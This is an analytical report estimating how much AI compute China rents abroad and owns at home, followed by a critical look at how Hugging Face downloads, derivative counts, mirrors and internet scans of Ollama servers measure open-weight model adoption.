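A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia appears in most records as a Malaysian chip. Only the rental contract links it to China, and such contracts are private.

For years there was usually no export licence to look for either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

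### Known rentals and guesses about the rest

Some large deals have become public. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, plans to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud company. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the two deals come to roughly 90,000 and 37,500 H100e. But some contracts cover data centres still under construction, so the number of chips reserved can be well above the number in use.

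ChinaTalk gave each known overseas project a range of possible sizes in its April 2026 simulation. The largest uncertainty was a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. The range for a smaller company, INF Tech, was much tighter because its chip count had been confirmed. For rentals in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, ChinaTalk relied on tender documents and other reports. It then scaled up the result:

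rented chips = chips in known projects × multiplier for unknown projects

The median estimate for rented chips was about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That was 36% of ChinaTalk's total for China in April, compared with about a fifth in its newer model.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound, 670,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), counts only the computing capacity that Chinese companies are reported to rent. The upper bound, 9 million H100e, is an estimate of all the capacity that cloud companies could rent to anyone.

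| Step in the upper bound | H100e left |
|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies with no cloud business | 16 million |
| Remove chips that serve the leading American AI laboratories | 11 million |
| Sort through the remaining, smaller owners | 9 million |

The upper bound would be the true number only if Chinese companies rented every available chip. It may also overstate how many chips are for rent, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that the big cloud companies rent out only part of what they own. King thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. That would be about 7% of the 9 million, and ChinaTalk's median would be 11%.

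The lower bound is valid only if the reported projects are finished. A cluster announced for 2027 shouldn't count towards chips in use in 2026.

ChinaTalk's multiplier implies a detection rate, the share of rented capacity that reporters have found. If its known projects also added up to 670,000 H100e, its median would imply a multiplier of about 1.5 and a detection rate of 65%. At the 25% detection rate that Epoch AI uses for smuggling, the same projects would imply a total of 2.7 million H100e. Rentals are probably easier to find than smuggled chips because companies had less reason to hide them, but nobody has measured how much easier.

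An analyst who adds rented chips to smuggled ones also has to avoid counting the same chips twice. For example, Megaspeed's missing chips could be in China or in a South-East Asian data centre serving Chinese customers, but not both.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in South-East Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. A reader commented that this delay shouldn't matter much and that Chinese limits on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, because training needs very fast links between the chips in a cluster, but the engineers can be far away.

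### What the November 2026 rule will record

BIS's new licence rule for rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and covers data centres that serve companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or roughly 760 H100s. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so an H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s would total more than 100 times the threshold.

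The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies, it needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

Besides the licence applications, the rule creates other records:

- Suppliers can ship to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence if they report the shipments every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents of these reports, which include the buyer's ultimate parent, any additional end users, the product, its TPP and the quantity.
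- Data centres that provide computing only for recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, don't need a licence. But the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is and how much TPP it gets, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- Exporters are expected to keep evidence of how each foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If a data centre won't provide this, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

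These records go to BIS or stay with the companies, so outsiders would learn the total only if BIS published it. The monthly reports cover new shipments rather than chips already in place. Small rentals are also exempt, so a hundred unconnected data centres could each rent 700 H100s' worth of computing to Chinese companies, 70,000 in all, without needing a licence. The rule is aimed at foreign data centres, so the records would apparently also leave out rentals inside the United States.

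Malaysia may provide a separate count. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would show how many chips are there and give some idea of how heavily they are used, but not who is renting them.

Past rentals may never appear in any of these records. A data centre that ends a Chinese contract before the February deadline has no reason to apply for a licence. Operators may be reluctant to describe old contracts because BIS now says some of them were already illegal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, without specifying whether this included renting. BIS says it did, and according to WilmerHale's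 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency applies the rule where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier rentals "contestable". If BIS is right, some of the largest rentals belong in the unauthorised channel rather than the unreported one. WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has legal authority to impose all of the new rule, since BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access. A successful court challenge could end the reporting before it produces a useful series of figures.

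### Counting work instead of chips

Another approach is to estimate how much AI work Chinese companies do and convert it into chips. In principle this includes rented chips without anyone having to find them, because it counts the work wherever it runs. ChinaTalk published such an estimate by Nick Corvino in April 2026, the day after it published another writer's count of China's chip supply. The two writers compared their numbers only after finishing, and both got about 2.8 million H100e.

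Corvino starts with inference, and estimates that serving all of China's AI users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. The rest of the calculation is:

inference chips installed = 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

training chips installed = 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip ≈ 128,000

minimum installed base ≈ 558,000

total stock = 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

Business use of models is the largest part of the 237,000, at 50,000. Corvino bases this on an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations each used over 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 each used over 10 billion. At those minimums, they used about 290 trillion tokens a year, which would take about 41,000 H100s if each processes 0.8 million tokens an hour. Corvino adds guesses for OpenAI's competitors, then assumes that Chinese business use is 40% of the American total. His 50,000 for China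 therefore implies 125,000 for the United States, and OpenAI's disclosure accounts for only a third of that.

Other parts of the estimate have even less evidence behind them. Corvino allows 30,000 H100e for the recommendation systems of apps such as Douyin, and 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial AI. He is least confident in the 45,000 figure.

Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e, but at the speed he uses for businesses, they would need nearly 16,000. The lower number could be right if casual users get much smaller models, which take less compute to run. Using the higher number would add only 6% to the inference total, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the assumed speed.

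For training, he starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and multiplies them by 1.5, because he thinks Chinese laboratories understate how much computing they use. His estimate of 298 million chip-hours a year equals about 71 training runs of that adjusted size, spread over large and small laboratories, state bodies, and developers of video models and self-driving cars. He assumes training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, which gives the 2,336 hours per chip.

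### The error in the last step

Dividing the 558,000 by 0.20 counts idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that is "doing anything at a given moment", so the number being divided should include only active chips. But the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests, which were added by dividing by 0.55, and training chips idle between runs, which were added by using a 2,336-hour year.

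Suppose a company owns 100 chips and 20 of them are busy. Dividing 20 by 20% gives the correct total, 100. Dividing 20 by 55% first gives 36 chips, and dividing that by 20% gives 182.

The average number of active training chips is the year's training hours divided by the hours in a year:

active training chips = 298 million ÷ 8,760 ≈ 34,000

total stock = (237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million

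Corvino's published total also conflicts with his own range for utilisation. If China had 2.8 million H100e and 271,000 were active, the active share would be 9.7%, just below his range of 10% to 30%.

The corrected figure could be too low, because Corvino's 55% allows for chips that are waiting for data from memory, and those chips are arguably active. The most generous count would include every installed inference chip and every chip in a running training cluster, about 474,000 in all.

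| What is divided by the active share | At 30% | At 20% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 558,000, as published | 1.9 million | 2.8 million | 5.6 million |
| 271,000 active chips | 0.9 million | 1.4 million | 2.7 million |
| 474,000, the most generous reading | 1.6 million | 2.4 million | 4.7 million |

Dividing 558,000 by 20% would be correct if only 20% of purchased chips had been installed, but that would mean four out of five chips in China were in transit, in storage or not yet switched on. If installation takes one or two quarters, roughly 60–80% of the world's chips were running at the end of 2025. Applying that share to China would give a total of only 700,000 to 930,000 H100e.

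After the correction, ChinaTalk's two estimates no longer closely agree, because the corrected figure of 1.4 million is half the supply-side total. The corrected range of 0.9 to 2.7 million still overlaps with the supply-side range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but ranges this wide would overlap even if one estimate were badly wrong. ChinaTalk took the original match as a sign that its estimates were roughly right, though Corvino warned that both could be wrong in ways that cancelled out.

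He also suggested that an estimate of demand could show how much computing Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100e inside China. Subtracting that from the published 2.8 million leaves 1 million, almost exactly ChinaTalk's separate estimate of rentals, but subtracting it from 1.4 million gives a negative number.

### How busy are China's chips?

Corvino based his 20% figure on conversations and on the range others commonly suggest. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, also mentions utilisation as low as 20%, but only in some facilities, which suggests that the national average is higher.

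Chips can be idle even where demand is strong. Researchers found that 17.7% of the GPUs in Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace served only 1.35% of the requests, according to a passage quoted under *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. Each of those GPUs handled about a sixteenth as many requests as each of the others, because it was reserved for a model that few people used. Alibaba's new system lets such models share chips. The same number of chips can then do more work, so a utilisation rate from one year may be wrong for the next.

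Reports of shortages are hard to reconcile with a fleet that is 80% idle. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several leading Chinese AI companies, concluded that a lack of computing power was holding them back. Both could be true if the idle chips are old, hard to program or owned by somebody else. In that case, a large national total would be a poor measure of what the leading companies can do.

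Corvino's forecasts for the end of 2026 also depend on utilisation staying the same. He thinks global token use grows fivefold each year, and calculates that China would need about 11 million H100e if inference work grew that much. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than a tenth of that. But if China had 2.8 million H100e with under 10% active, it could do five times as much inference on the same chips by raising the active share to 44%.

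### China's official capacity figures

The figure of 1,590,000 petaflops (1,590 exaflops) that a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk also appears in the *Digital China Development Report 2025* from China's National Data Administration, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). China's industry ministry has published comparable totals of 788 exaflops for June 2025, according to Gu's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (2025), and 1,882 exaflops for March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

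None of the three reports says whether these are 8-bit or 16-bit operations, so each total again has two possible values in H100e.

| Date | Exaflops | H100e if 8-bit | H100e if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 800,000 | 1.6 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 950,000 | 1.9 million |

Other formats are possible. If the total counted 8-bit speeds with the gain from skipping zeros, the end-2025 figure would fall to 400,000 H100e. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is very unlikely. An H100 performs only about 67 trillion such operations per second, so China would have had nearly 24 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world.

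The American TPP measure avoids most of this ambiguity. It multiplies speed by the number of bits, so an H100 gets the same score at 8 bits as at 16. The definition in GOMSA (2026) also excludes any gain from skipping zeros and uses a chip's highest score if its scores differ.

Outside estimates fit the 16-bit reading of China's figure better than the 8-bit one. Epoch AI says the nearly 300,000 H100e in known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic total of somewhat over 1.1 million. Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.8 million. The 16-bit figure of 1.6 million falls between those two totals, as it would if the official count included some of the smuggled chips. The 8-bit figure of 800,000 is below even the legal and domestic total.

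The growth in the official figures is harder to explain if they are measured at 16 bits than at 8. The ministry's total rose 2.4-fold in nine months, which at 16 bits would mean an extra 1.1 million H100e. Huawei would have supplied about 400,000 of those at its estimated 2025 production rate. The other 700,000 would have to come from smaller Chinese designers, smuggled chips, older chips installed late, or a change in what the ministry counts. At 8 bits the increase would be about 550,000 H100e.

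If the 16-bit reading is correct, China had about 1.6 million H100e at home at the end of 2025. Rentals of 670,000 to 1 million would bring the total to 2.3–2.6 million, and Corvino's 271,000 active chips would be 10–12% of it. For 20% of the chips to be active, Chinese companies would have to be doing about 70–95% more work than he counted. Given the reported shortages, it seems more likely that he missed some of the work than that nearly nine in ten chips were idle. Corvino warned that this method always leaves out some kind of use the analyst didn't think of.

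## What does a download count of an open-weight model measure?

A count of chips doesn't show which models run on them. Most published measures of an open-weight model's popularity start from its downloads on Hugging Face. What those numbers mean depends on which requests the site counts as downloads and how often the same user can add to the total.

### What Hugging Face counts

A model's repository usually holds many files, because developers split large models into pieces and often offer several formats. If every file counted, one user downloading a model once could add dozens of downloads to the total. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site therefore counts only requests for certain "query files". By default these are small settings files, chiefly config.json, but the query files differ for some software libraries.

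Hugging Face adds one to a model's download count for every request for a query file, including HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it. Software that already has a copy of the model may send a HEAD request to check whether the file has changed, so the count can rise without a download. Download figures also aren't deduplicated by user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. For datasets, by contrast, all the files that one internet address takes from a dataset within five minutes count as a single download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*.

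The count can also miss real downloads. In a forum thread called *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer reported that Hugging Face did not count downloads of their model. After they added a dummy settings file, requests for that file did count. The count can also be too high for models in GGUF, a file format that people use to run compressed models on ordinary computers. Every GGUF file counts separately, so someone who copies a whole repository with 20 of them adds 20 downloads.

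Hugging Face publishes each model's downloads for the past 30 days and an all-time total, but the all-time total can fall. Between 8 and 13 June 2026, the total for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, and the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped 10%, according to *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). Hugging Face's staff called this a known issue. Researchers who calculate daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next would have gotten negative numbers for these models that week.

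### The same use, very different counts

Suppose two companies each run a model on 1,000 servers and handle the same number of customers. The first company's servers start afresh every day and download the model from Hugging Face each time. The second company downloaded the model once and copied it to its servers over its own network.

| How the company gets the model | Raw count in 30 days | Count with one download per user per day |
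|---|---|---|
| 1,000 servers fetch it daily through one account | 30,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 servers fetch it daily from separate addresses, without an account | 30,000 | up to 30,000 |
| 1,000 servers keep a copy but check daily for changes, through one account | 30,000 | up to 30 |
| One download, copied internally | 1 | 1 |

The right-hand column assumes that Hugging Face identifies a user by account, or by internet address if the user hasn't logged in, as it does in the detailed logs it sells to publishers. Removing repeats brings the first company's count much closer to the second's if the first company's servers share an account, but changes it little if they don't. Neither count reflects how much work the servers do, and the second company's count would stay at one even if it expanded to 10,000 servers.

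### A cleaned count of the whole site

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal records to reduce these distortions. Their data cover 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, after three kinds of cleaning:

- **Repeats:** each user adds at most one download per model per day.
- **Rarely used models:** the study drops models with fewer than 200 downloads. This leaves 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the site, with 97.6% of the downloads.
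- **Old models:** the main results count a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation.

The age limit is there because outdated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, automated tests of code changes to vLLM, a program for running models, download a small model called OPT-125M. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 1.55 billion raw downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, old model that turns text into numbers for searching. That is 70% of the cleaned count for all 851,000 models over five years.

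Counting downloads only in the year after a model's release also excludes real use. Meta's Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, and one version was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, but none of its downloads after July 2025 would count. The limit therefore favours developers who release new models often, as Alibaba does. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* tests a six-month limit and no limit. Under both, concentration falls and then rises again in 2025, but older models count for far more when there is no limit.

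The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The concentration index is 1 if one developer has all the downloads and close to 0 if thousands have equal shares. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads, and the United States had more than 60%. Longpre and colleagues put the index for 2021 at about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but these numbers are probably swapped. An index of 0.6 for developers would require one developer to have at least 60% of downloads, which is the most that Google, Meta and OpenAI had combined. Concentration then fell as hobbyists and online communities published their own models, and began to rise again in 2025 with DeepSeek and Qwen.

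Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers 15.8%. China led for the first time, but its lead of 1.3 percentage points is small compared with the 57.6% of downloads that went to models from unaffiliated users and international groups, which the study doesn't assign to any country. Many of those downloads may be of adapted Chinese or American models.

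Press reports gave China a much bigger lead. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* has a table, attributed to the same study, that gives China 44.2% of downloads and the United States 27.9%. The total works out to about 6.1 billion downloads, nearly three times the cleaned count for all five years. The table's figures probably come from the study's public dashboard, which uses Hugging Face's raw figures. AI World used that dashboard and also found a Chinese share of over 45%. Longpre and colleagues warn that the dashboard gives "slightly different results", but here China's lead grew from 1.3 percentage points to 16.3.

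### The ATOM Report's chosen models

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) selected about 1,500 models that they consider central to the field, rather than cleaning data on every model. They include prominent models released since ChatGPT that take in and produce text, and leave out image generators and search models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered, so the national totals don't show who uses the models.

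By this measure, China overtook the United States in late July 2025.

| Developer's region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9× |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1× |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5× |

Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or 82%. The other Chinese models had about 208 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama. Most of Qwen's lead comes from small models, which are cheap to run and which developers often use in automated tests. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek led with 47% of downloads.

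Lambert and Brand changed their method at almost the same time as China took the lead in downloads. Up to 10 July 2025, they removed days on which a model's downloads were far outside its usual range. From August 2025 they added new downloads without this filter, so only later spikes count in full. The filter may have removed many downloads, since Lambert and Brand give totals of both more than 3 billion and 2.04 billion for their models and don't explain the difference. China's lead of 428 million by March 2026 is probably too large for the filter to explain, but the date when China took the lead is less certain because the gap was only 23 million at the end of July 2025.

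In August 2026, the same team launched a free dashboard with daily counts of downloads and derivative models by country and developer. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes the dashboard and a companion site that covers 792 models in more detail, including how much text they process through one online service.

Qwen's downloads have kept growing since March. In Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class, dated 23 May 2026, the 27 Qwen models alone have 1.32 billion downloads in total. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba said in August that its models had received more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face's figures for 2026 were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

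Alibaba's number is hard to compare with the ATOM Report's. Qwen had 154 million downloads in February, and six months at that rate would give about 920 million. Downloads may have grown quickly, but Alibaba may also have counted kinds of models that the ATOM Report leaves out, or downloads from other sites. Even 920 million would put Alibaba well ahead of Google and Meta.

### The Relative Adoption Metric

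Small models get so many more downloads than large ones that a developer can lead the totals simply by releasing small models. Lambert (2026), in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*, proposed comparing each model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM = model's downloads ÷ median downloads of the ten most downloaded models in its size class at the same age

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had about 10 million downloads 90 days after its release. It scored 40 on the January 2026 version of the metric, which implies a median of about 250,000 downloads for the leading models of its size. A score of 1 means a model is on course to join the top ten.

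In May, Lambert and Brand changed the formula to divide by the tenth-highest count from a pool of 20 leading models instead of the median of the top ten, and the score for GPT-OSS 120B fell to 21.7. The new divisor was higher than the old one, at about 475,000, probably because the new pool includes recent models that grew faster. Normally the tenth-highest count would be below the median of the top ten, which would raise the score. A model's score can therefore halve even if its downloads stay the same.

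| Model | Size class (parameters) | Downloads at 90 days | Tenth place, roughly | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek OCR | 1–5 billion | 12.8 million | 3.4 million | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100–250 billion | 10.3 million | 475,000 | 21.7 |
| GLM-5 | over 250 billion | 8.1 million | 1.1 million | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | over 250 billion | 648,000 | 1.1 million | 0.6 |

DeepSeek OCR had more downloads than GPT-OSS 120B but less than a fifth of its score, because the score corrects for model size, as Lambert intended. But the score also depends on how many downloads other models in the same size class get. A model needs more than twice as many downloads to rank tenth in the largest class as in the one below it, so GPT-OSS 120B would score only about 9 if it were in the largest class.

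The metric doesn't correct for repeated requests, internal copies or compressed versions that other people upload. It also compares new models with ones that came out when Hugging Face had less traffic, which tends to raise the scores of new releases.

Lambert designed the metric to identify important models within 30 to 90 days, but it missed DeepSeek V3.2. Lambert and Brand say this model underperformed, yet by 23 May it had 16 million downloads and ranked fourth in the largest class. It was then less than 180 days old, so more than 15 million of those downloads happened in less than three months. Many new users could explain the jump, but so could a single cloud company whose servers download the model every time they start.

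### Forecasts from derivative models

Another way to judge a model's influence is to count its derivatives, the new models that other people make from it. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, borrowed a formula that predicts citations of scientific papers:

derivatives after t months = e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter μ sets how soon the growth comes, σ sets how long it lasts, and λ sets the final total.

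The curve fits the past growth of many models well, but it doesn't necessarily forecast their future growth well. As t grows, Φ approaches 1, so the predicted final number of derivatives is e^λ − 1. For Qwen1.5-0.5B, the fitted λ of 21.2 implies about 1.7 billion derivatives, while Hugging Face had fewer than 3 million public models of all kinds in August 2026. The formula couldn't fit the data at all for ten of the 50 models with the most derivatives, including Llama 3.1 8B.

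Bhandari and colleagues also applied the curve to downloads. They forecast from 20 days of data that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. The ATOM Report lists 24.8 million downloads for it after 16 months, so the forecast was more than 50 times too high.

### Where do compressed copies belong?

Many people download a compressed version of a model from a third party's repository instead of the developer's, and Hugging Face credits the download to the third party's repository. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team made 54.

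These copies change the rankings a lot. In Longpre and colleagues' data on recent models, the most downloaded publisher was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models, with 16.4% of downloads. DeepSeek had 9.6%, a repackager called comfy had 5.4%, and Qwen had 4.6%. Without lmstudio-community, comfy and a third repackager, mlx-community, DeepSeek ranks first with 12.7% and Qwen second with 6.1%. Crediting the repackaged models to their original developers could change the order again. For example, Qwen would have 21% if all of lmstudio-community's downloads were of Qwen models, though not all of them are.

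Counting even a developer's own compressed versions can turn an apparent disappointment into a success. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 had 335,000 downloads at 30 days and a RAM score of 0.49 in the January version. In the May version it had 1.1 million at the same age and a score of 1.76, probably because Lambert and Brand had started adding together downloads of the different formats a developer publishes.

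Lambert and Brand leave GGUF and similar copies out of their count of derivatives, since converting a file is much less work than training a new version. Hugging Face's own totals are broader. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's August 2026 report lists 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. If Qwen's total includes the 28,531 GGUF conversions, removing them would leave about 123,000, and Qwen would still be first.

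### How easily could someone inflate the numbers?

Download counts have become a measure of influence in the AI race between the United States and China, as Rai notes, so developers and their supporters have a reason to want high counts. Inflating them appears easy under Hugging Face's published rules. A script that sent ten HEAD requests a second for a model's config.json would add 26 million downloads in 30 days, more than DeepSeek-R1 has had in its lifetime, without ever downloading the model. Hugging Face may block such traffic or remove it later, but its public rules don't describe how.

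In *Report*, a post on one model's page, llama-anon asked whether the download counter was broken because an audio classifier showed 758 million downloads in a month, or about 292 every second. A fault in the counter, a badly written program or deliberate inflation could all produce such a figure, and the public count gives no way to tell them apart.

Counting one download per user per day would reduce the script's 26 million downloads a month to 30. Someone with 1,000 accounts or internet addresses could still add 30,000 downloads a month, which would matter for a little-known model but not for Qwen. The ATOM Report's old filter would have caught a sudden burst of downloads, but not a script that had run steadily since the model's release.

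Derivative counts are open to abuse too. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives with more than five downloads, but six requests are enough to pass that threshold, and they attribute a jump in June 2024 mostly to spam that passed it. Hugging Face sells detailed logs that record each request's type, its country and a coded identity for the user, which would expose many of these tricks. But only the organisation that published a model can buy its logs, so outside researchers can't use them to check a company's download numbers or its claims about them.

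## How are open-weight models counted after they leave the main repository?

Even Hugging Face's detailed logs cover only requests to its own servers, so they miss copies that people share through other websites, cloud services or company networks.

### Routes outside Hugging Face

ModelScope, which Alibaba started with the China Computer Federation, is China's largest repository of open models. *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that it grew from 16 million users in June 2025 to 25 million in March 2026, when it held 170,000 models. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. ModelScope seems to have more registered users but less than a tenth as many models, though neither count measures downloads.

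eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports that Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads covers all platforms, while Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion on its own site in the first seven months of 2026. Comparing the two figures gives a rough idea of how many downloads happen outside Hugging Face, but the period Alibaba's figure covers is unclear. Rai dates it to the past six months, and CCPIT calls it cumulative.

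- **If it covers six months:** Hugging Face's share would be about 1.75 billion, which leaves 1.25 billion downloads (42%) on other platforms.
- **If it is cumulative:** Hugging Face's downloads from before 2026 also have to come off. Data from Lambert and Brand put those at roughly 650 million, which leaves only about 300 million (10%).

Alibaba also claims more than 300,000 derivative models, about twice the number that Hugging Face lists. Some of the rest are probably on ModelScope, and Alibaba may define a derivative more loosely than Hugging Face does.

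China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so users there often go to ModelScope or to a mirror, a site that passes on Hugging Face's files. A mirror that forwards every request still adds to the raw download count, but one that keeps its own copy adds a download only when it refreshes the file. Removing repeated downloads by the same user can make the undercount worse. If 10,000 people fetch a model through a mirror and Hugging Face sees only the mirror's address, they may be counted as a single download that day.

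Many people use open-weight models without visiting the main repository. Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own computer, downloads them from its own library. Cloud companies keep copies of popular models and sell access to them. Alibaba distributes Qwen this way to businesses in South-East Asia and Africa.

Peer-to-peer sharing leaves even less of a record. About a week after Meta released the first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another. After that, Meta's list of approved researchers no longer showed who had the model. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but this didn't remove the ones people had already downloaded.

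A researcher can join a BitTorrent exchange and count the internet addresses taking part, because the system gives each user the addresses of the others. This count misses anyone who has finished downloading and left, and any copy passed on by other means.

### Bans and licence limits

Restrictions on a model often change where people use it, so use can appear to fall more than it has. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek over alleged security risks, and that Microsoft has banned its employees from using it. Yet Microsoft's cloud has offered DeepSeek-R1 to customers since January 2025. Someone who switches from DeepSeek's app to a copy on an American cloud drops out of the app's user count but still uses a DeepSeek model.

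Licences can also make download counts understate use. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images grants no rights to companies based in the European Union, but it lets Europeans use products that contain those models. A European firm that obeys the licence can't download the model, so it may use an American supplier's product instead. If 500 firms used the same supplier, its single download would replace 500 potential ones. A firm that ignores the licence could download the model from a third party's repository, and that download wouldn't appear in Meta's own count either.

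### Scanning the internet for running models

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting, or using a common method of installing it on servers, opens it to the whole internet without a password. Researchers can then find the server by trying every public address and request a list of the models stored on it.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day scan with the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Nearly a third were in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The order was the same whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online.

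The total of 175,108 includes every host that ever appeared, and 36% of them appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts produced 76% of the observations. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses in total, more than 11 times the average of 13,254 exposed on any one day.

Even the cumulative figure counts addresses rather than servers, and a server's address can change. A home server that gets a new address every week could appear as 52 servers in a year. Some addresses also disappear and later return. Xu and colleagues recorded about 775 arrivals a day, roughly twice the average number of new addresses per day over the year, so about half of the arrivals were addresses they had seen before.

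Ollama's family names are also misleading because they identify a model's architecture (the design of its network), not its developer. In the data from Xu and colleagues, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 account for 1.22 million observations, but the whole "deepseek2" family has only 317,000. DeepSeek made its small R1 models by further training Qwen and Llama models, so they carry those families' labels. The "llama" family, with 46% of all observations, also includes models from Mistral and Hugging Face that use Llama's architecture.

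Hugging Face's SmolLM2, a tiny model of 135 million parameters, was the most common model. By January 2026 it was on about 6,400 servers a day, or roughly 40% of those exposed. Xu and colleagues suggest that many people install Ollama with a common model and then leave it alone. Some of these servers could be decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Decoys might also help explain why an old version of Ollama with a well-known security flaw became more common during the year.

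A stored model may also sit unused. Servers on home and telecoms networks held more models on average than other servers, but SentinelLABS found they were less likely to be running one when scanned.

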